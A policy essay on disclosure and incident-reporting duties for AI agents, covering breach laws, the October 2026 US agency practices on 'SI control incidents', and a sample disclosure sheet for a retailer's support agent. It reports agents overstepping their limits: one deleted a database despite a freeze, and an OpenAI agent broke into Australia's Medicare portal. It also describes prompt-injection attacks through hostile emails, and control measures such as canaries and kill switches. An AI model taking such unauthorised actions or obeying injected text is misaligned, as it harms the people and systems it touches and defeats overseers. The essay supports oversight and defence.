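Agents also deal with other companies' software, which Article 50 doesn't protect. When a customer's shopping agent visits the retailer's website, it normally sends a user-agent string, a short text that names the program. Any program can send any name, so the string doesn't prove which program sent it. HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard from 2024, are harder to fake. The agent's operator publishes a public key, the agent signs its requests with the matching private key, and the website checks the signature. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests this way.

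The retailer can then be confident that a request came from OpenAI's service, but it doesn't know which customer the agent is working for or what that customer has allowed the agent to do. It needs a token that identifies both the user and the agent to know this.

The best argument for requiring such identifiers is that a website needs to recognise agents to set separate limits for them or investigate them after a fraud. But a shop that recognises agents can also block them or show them higher prices, and a permanent identifier could let websites track the person behind the agent. An identifier that names only the operator avoids most of the tracking but doesn't prevent shops from blocking agents.

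### What the law requires after an incident

The stranger who took over the customer's account could see her address and past orders. Under the GDPR and its UK version, that access is a personal data breach. The retailer must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to the customer is high, the retailer must also tell her without undue delay. A developer that hosts the agent and notices the breach first must notify the retailer. Accidental loss and destruction of personal data also count as breaches, so an agent that deletes customer records by mistake can trigger the same duties.

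Every US state has its own breach-notification law, which usually applies only after unauthorised access to certain types of personal information. Meta wrote to state attorneys general about Instagram because of these laws.

These duties apply whatever software was involved, so companies can't escape them by blaming an agent. But they depend on whether personal data was affected. If an agent leaks unreleased product designs or shuts down a service, breach-notification law may not require the company to disclose it. Even when the law does apply, it doesn't specifically require companies to report which agent acted or which permission it used.

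Disclosure rules can also leave out vulnerabilities that nobody has exploited. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product. EchoLeak would not have triggered this requirement, because Microsoft said nobody had exploited it. The Act may also not cover services that run entirely in the cloud.

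| Law | What triggers the duty | Who receives the information | Does it cover an agent's permissions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Supplying a general-purpose model | Companies building on the model; regulators on request | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | An AI system that interacts with people | Those people | No |
| SB 53 (California) | Releasing a frontier model; a critical safety incident | The public; the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days | No |
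| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Similar to SB 53 | The public; the state, within 72 hours of an incident | No |
| GDPR | Handling personal data; a breach of it | The company that hired the processor; authorities and affected people after a breach | Partly, through contracts and audits |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | An actively exploited vulnerability | Authorities and affected users | Only if the exploited flaw involves them |

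### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a set of ten voluntary practices. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes during model tests. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA was thinking particularly of unreleased systems with reduced safeguards. The agencies add that the practices "may also apply" to companies that deploy such agents.

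The central term, "SI control incident", means an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set, written or unwritten. The agencies count an attacker's instructions as instructions. A footnote lists actions caused by prompt injection or by a deliberately sabotaged model as examples of instructed actions.

By this definition, the deletion of Lemkin's database on Replit was probably a control incident, because the agent ignored a freeze and no attacker was involved. PixelLeak probably was too, since companies expect private screenshots to stay private even if no policy mentions public repositories. EchoLeak was not, and neither was the retailer's November takeover if the impostor's email caused it.

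The retailer would already be familiar with much of the advice, such as least privilege, allowlists and a fast way to stop an agent, but some of it goes further. According to a summary in the National Law Review, organisations should plant "canaries", traps that raise an alarm if an agent strays outside its boundary, and record the actions their software refused as well as those it allowed. They should also check, before restarting an agent after an incident, that the new controls would have caught it, for instance by replaying the agent's actions.

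The last three practices concern disclosure. The operator should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including systems it used only to reach someone else's. The operator should file any reports the law requires, then voluntarily share details of incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA. It should also inform the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

Ariel Parnes, an executive at a security vendor, objects in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026) that the practices leave victims "dangerously exposed". The headline is slightly unfair, because the practices do call for operators to notify victims. But the practices are voluntary, so they give victims no right to be told. A company whose agent obeyed a hostile email could also decide that the practices didn't apply.

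Investigators may not know at first whether an incident meets the definition. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* cites an expert at BeyondTrust who argues that when an incident occurs, the agent's credentials and actions are on record but its intention is usually unknown. BeyondTrust sells identity security, so it has a commercial reason to emphasize credentials, but Carla's investigation supports the point because even a good log couldn't have proved why the agent changed the account.

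The agencies explain their choice in another footnote. Existing federal definitions already cover a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. In a control incident, the AI system causes the problem, and it may do harm without attacking any computer, for example by making an unauthorised payment. Companies had asked for something like this. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that its existing definitions didn't fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

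Separating prompt injections from uninstructed actions is useful because they need different repairs. After a prompt injection, the operator needs to find the hostile text and anyone else who received it. After an uninstructed action, the operator needs to examine the model and its training. But the distinction is a poor basis for deciding whom to notify, since the owner of a compromised system has to do much the same work in either case.

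NIST may close part of the gap. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its main incident guidance and is considering separate parts for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Prompt injection would fit best in the cybersecurity part. In a March report on monitoring AI systems after release, NIST (2026) also noted repeated calls from deployers for guidance on methods such as incident monitoring.

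### The delay in the Medicare case

A victim can wait months for notice of a breach when that notice depends on the company whose agent caused it. On 19 June 2026 Australian time (18 June in the US), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said this was "way too long", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

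Emails and text messages released in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes, make it possible to divide up the delay.

| Period | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | OpenAI's security team recorded the incident by the end of this period, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI had a record of the incident but had not told the agency that runs the portal |
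| 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours | OpenAI's email sat unread in an inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 to 15 September | 4 days | The agency confirmed the vulnerability and took the portal offline |
| 15 to 19 September | 4 days | Word reached the Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator |

A 72-hour deadline would have helped only after OpenAI knew about the incident. If the clock had started on 12 August, the agency would have been notified by 15 August, 26 days sooner than it was. Shortening the first 54 days, before OpenAI knew, would have required better monitoring. OpenAI sent its notice to the agency's published address for vulnerability reports. Outsiders who find a flaw normally use such an address, but it was a poor choice for a company whose own agent had used the flaw.

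Breach-notification law would probably not have forced an earlier warning. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and a government briefing described the incident as low impact. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, citing Australia's ABC, reports that government sources thought OpenAI was unlikely to have broken Australian law. Assistant minister Andrew Charlton said incident reports should be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's was not. The government set up a taskforce to look for gaps in the reporting rules, among other things.

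A US Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA. The bill would protect the Pentagon, but not an outside organisation like the Australian agency.

### A disclosure sheet for the support agent

Arguments about disclosure are easier to judge with an example. Suppose the retailer has tightened its permissions since November and fills in the sheet below, whose details are invented, for its support agent. The public column is for anyone, including the customers whose data the agent reads, while the restricted column is for parties that have signed a confidentiality agreement. The developer would show its share of the restricted column to buyers such as the retailer, and the retailer would show the rest to its auditor, its insurer and other companies that connect to the agent.

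| Item | Public | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Data reached | Names, addresses, orders and support emails; no card numbers | The exact tables and fields, and the companies that process them |
| Actions possible | Answers questions, makes small refunds to the original card, changes a delivery address after the customer signs in; cannot change login emails | Every tool, the conditions on each call, the £100 refund threshold and the daily total |
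| Credentials | The agent has its own identity, and its permissions expire after each task | Scopes, token lifetimes, and how to revoke access at night; never the keys themselves |
| Tests | Version 13, December 2026: 3 of 200 hostile emails led to a forbidden tool call, and the software blocked all three | The wording of the attacks, the full results and any weakness not yet fixed |
| Logs | The retailer keeps a record of each action for a year, and customers can ask what the agent did to their account | The fields recorded, where the log is stored and who can read it |
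| Known incidents | November 2026: an impostor took over one account; the agent can no longer change login emails | The timeline, the evidence and the remaining doubts about the cause |

The developer and the retailer have to complete the sheet together, because the developer knows how it tested its standard version and the retailer knows which credentials it issued. A well-run company should already have much of the information in the restricted column. Saul (2026), who leads the team that helps AWS customers with incidents, advises companies to list an AI system's accounts and keys, map its data flows and document how it fails, all before anything goes wrong. TechInformed describes guidance for organisations to ask their suppliers for an AI bill of materials, a list of the components in an AI system. For the support agent, the list would include the model and its version.

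### Compulsory disclosure

The argument for a legal duty to disclose is that some of the people affected can't negotiate for disclosure themselves. A customer of the retailer can't stop the agent from reading her address, and she may not know the agent exists. A developer with poor results benefits from withholding them, and its competitors gain little from publishing theirs if buyers can't compare them. The AI Agent Index found no public information for 135 of its 240 safety entries, so voluntary disclosure has not produced much.

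A law could require an entry in every row of the public column, in the same format for every agent. Facts about what data an agent can access and what actions it can take would matter most to customers, and none of the AI laws in the earlier table covers them.

The sheet could still be wrong. Before November, the retailer would have unknowingly published a false sheet, because it had overlooked how much the shared service account could access. A company can also change an agent's tools in an afternoon, so a sheet written by hand would soon be out of date. The rows on actions and credentials would be more reliable if software produced them from the permissions in force.

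Another objection is cost. Requiring a public sheet for an agent that tidies one employee's meeting notes would make little sense. Lawmakers could limit the duty to agents that can read many people's personal data or change their accounts. That duty would cover the retailer's agent, which the frontier-model laws miss because they apply according to the size of the model and its developer.

A duty to report incidents needs a workable definition of an incident. Gartner analyst Craig Porter told a conference that companies have no shared definition of an AI incident, according to TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era*. If the duty were based on effects, such as entering someone else's system or changing a customer's account without authority, companies could report an incident before establishing its cause. The duty would not necessarily produce many reports. One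 laboratory disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, Lebanon24 reports, although deployed agents may have more.

The strongest case is therefore for requiring operators to tell victims. Victims can't protect themselves from something they don't know about, the operator may be the only one who knows, and the Medicare case suggests that voluntary disclosure is slow. The case for requiring test results to be published is weaker, because nobody has shown that customers or small buyers would use them.

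### Voluntary standards

Those who prefer voluntary standards can point to how fast the technology changes. The agencies behind the October practices expect new technical solutions to keep changing the details. If a statute had fixed the right tests in early 2025, developers might still be required to run attacks that every current model resists.

Sellers also have a commercial reason to take part. The America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* notes that many organisations cite the lack of strong agent security standards as a reason to delay or abandon deployment. A developer that met a recognised standard could win those customers.

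Companies may also be more open about near-misses when an admission can't lead to a fine. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes the continuous exchange of safety knowledge from formal notice to a government body of a qualifying incident. A country could require the notice and keep the exchange voluntary. In their filings to NIST, Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network wanted a public database of AI vulnerabilities, similar to the existing catalogue of software flaws. It would support the exchange without forcing anyone to admit a breach.

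Under a voluntary standard, the retailer's sheet would probably be uneven. Its developer would fill in the test row if the results were good. The incident row would be the most likely to stay blank, because the retailer would lose customers by reporting incidents honestly, while a competitor that reported nothing would not. Anthropic and OpenAI have published unflattering results, so this isn't inevitable, but both companies are under far more scrutiny than a maker of support software.

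Voluntary practices can also acquire legal weight. The post in the National Law Review predicts that the October practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and that the new definitions will appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. If courts do use the practices that way, a company that ignored them might have to explain why, though usually only after the harm has occurred.

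### Contracts and audits

Buyers can also demand disclosure in their contracts. The retailer can ask for exactly what it needs, including details too sensitive to publish, and can sue if the answers are false. An auditor can check the tokens and logs directly, which the public can't do. Participants in NIST's May workshop wanted stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov.

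A good contract would give the retailer most of the developer's information listed in the restricted column. It might require the developer to report any incident affecting the retailer's data within 24 hours, hand over the agent's logs on request, and repeat the hostile-email tests whenever it changes the model. Similar terms for Ben's unapproved assistant would have made Carla's work that week much easier.

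A small retailer may not get answers to its questions about an agent from a large developer, which can offer every customer the same contract and loses little if one refuses it. Buyers could gain some leverage by acting together, for instance through a trade association that agrees on one set of questions, or through insurers that refuse cover without the answers.

Contracts also don't provide for public disclosure, and they don't cover third parties. The agency that runs Australia's Medicare portal was not a customer of the company whose agent broke in, so no clause entitled it to a warning. Similarly, a contract between the retailer and its developer would not help a courier whose system the support agent damaged, unless the courier had its own agreement.

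### Details that help attackers

Publication can do harm. If the retailer published its £100 refund threshold, a fraudster would ask for £99. If the developer published the wording of a hostile email that still worked, every company using the agent would be at risk until it had a fix. In the Medicare case, the portal stayed online for five days after OpenAI's email, and a public announcement during that time could have led others to the same flaw. The agency's head of cybersecurity wanted OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. Such an agreement would have protected the system during repairs, but it could also have helped a government avoid embarrassment.

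An old reply to this argument is Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 advice that a system's design should not be secret, and that its protection should depend on keys that are easy to guard and replace. If the support agent is safe only while nobody knows it can issue refunds, it isn't safe, because anyone can find out by asking for one. An attacker also learns very little from a statement that the agent can't change login emails, and the statement might persuade him to try elsewhere.

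The argument supports withholding the wording of attacks, the thresholds and the unfixed weaknesses, which make up most of the sheet's restricted column. It justifies almost none of the gaps in the public column, because it doesn't support hiding what kinds of data an agent can read, whether anyone has tested it, or that it has caused a breach.

Some weaknesses should also be kept secret only for a limited time. Microsoft disclosed the EchoLeak flaw after repairing it. The retailer and its developer could likewise disclose a weakness once the developer has fixed it, or after a set deadline if the developer hasn't. A deadline gives the developer a reason to hurry, but if it comes too soon, attackers will learn about a flaw they can still exploit.
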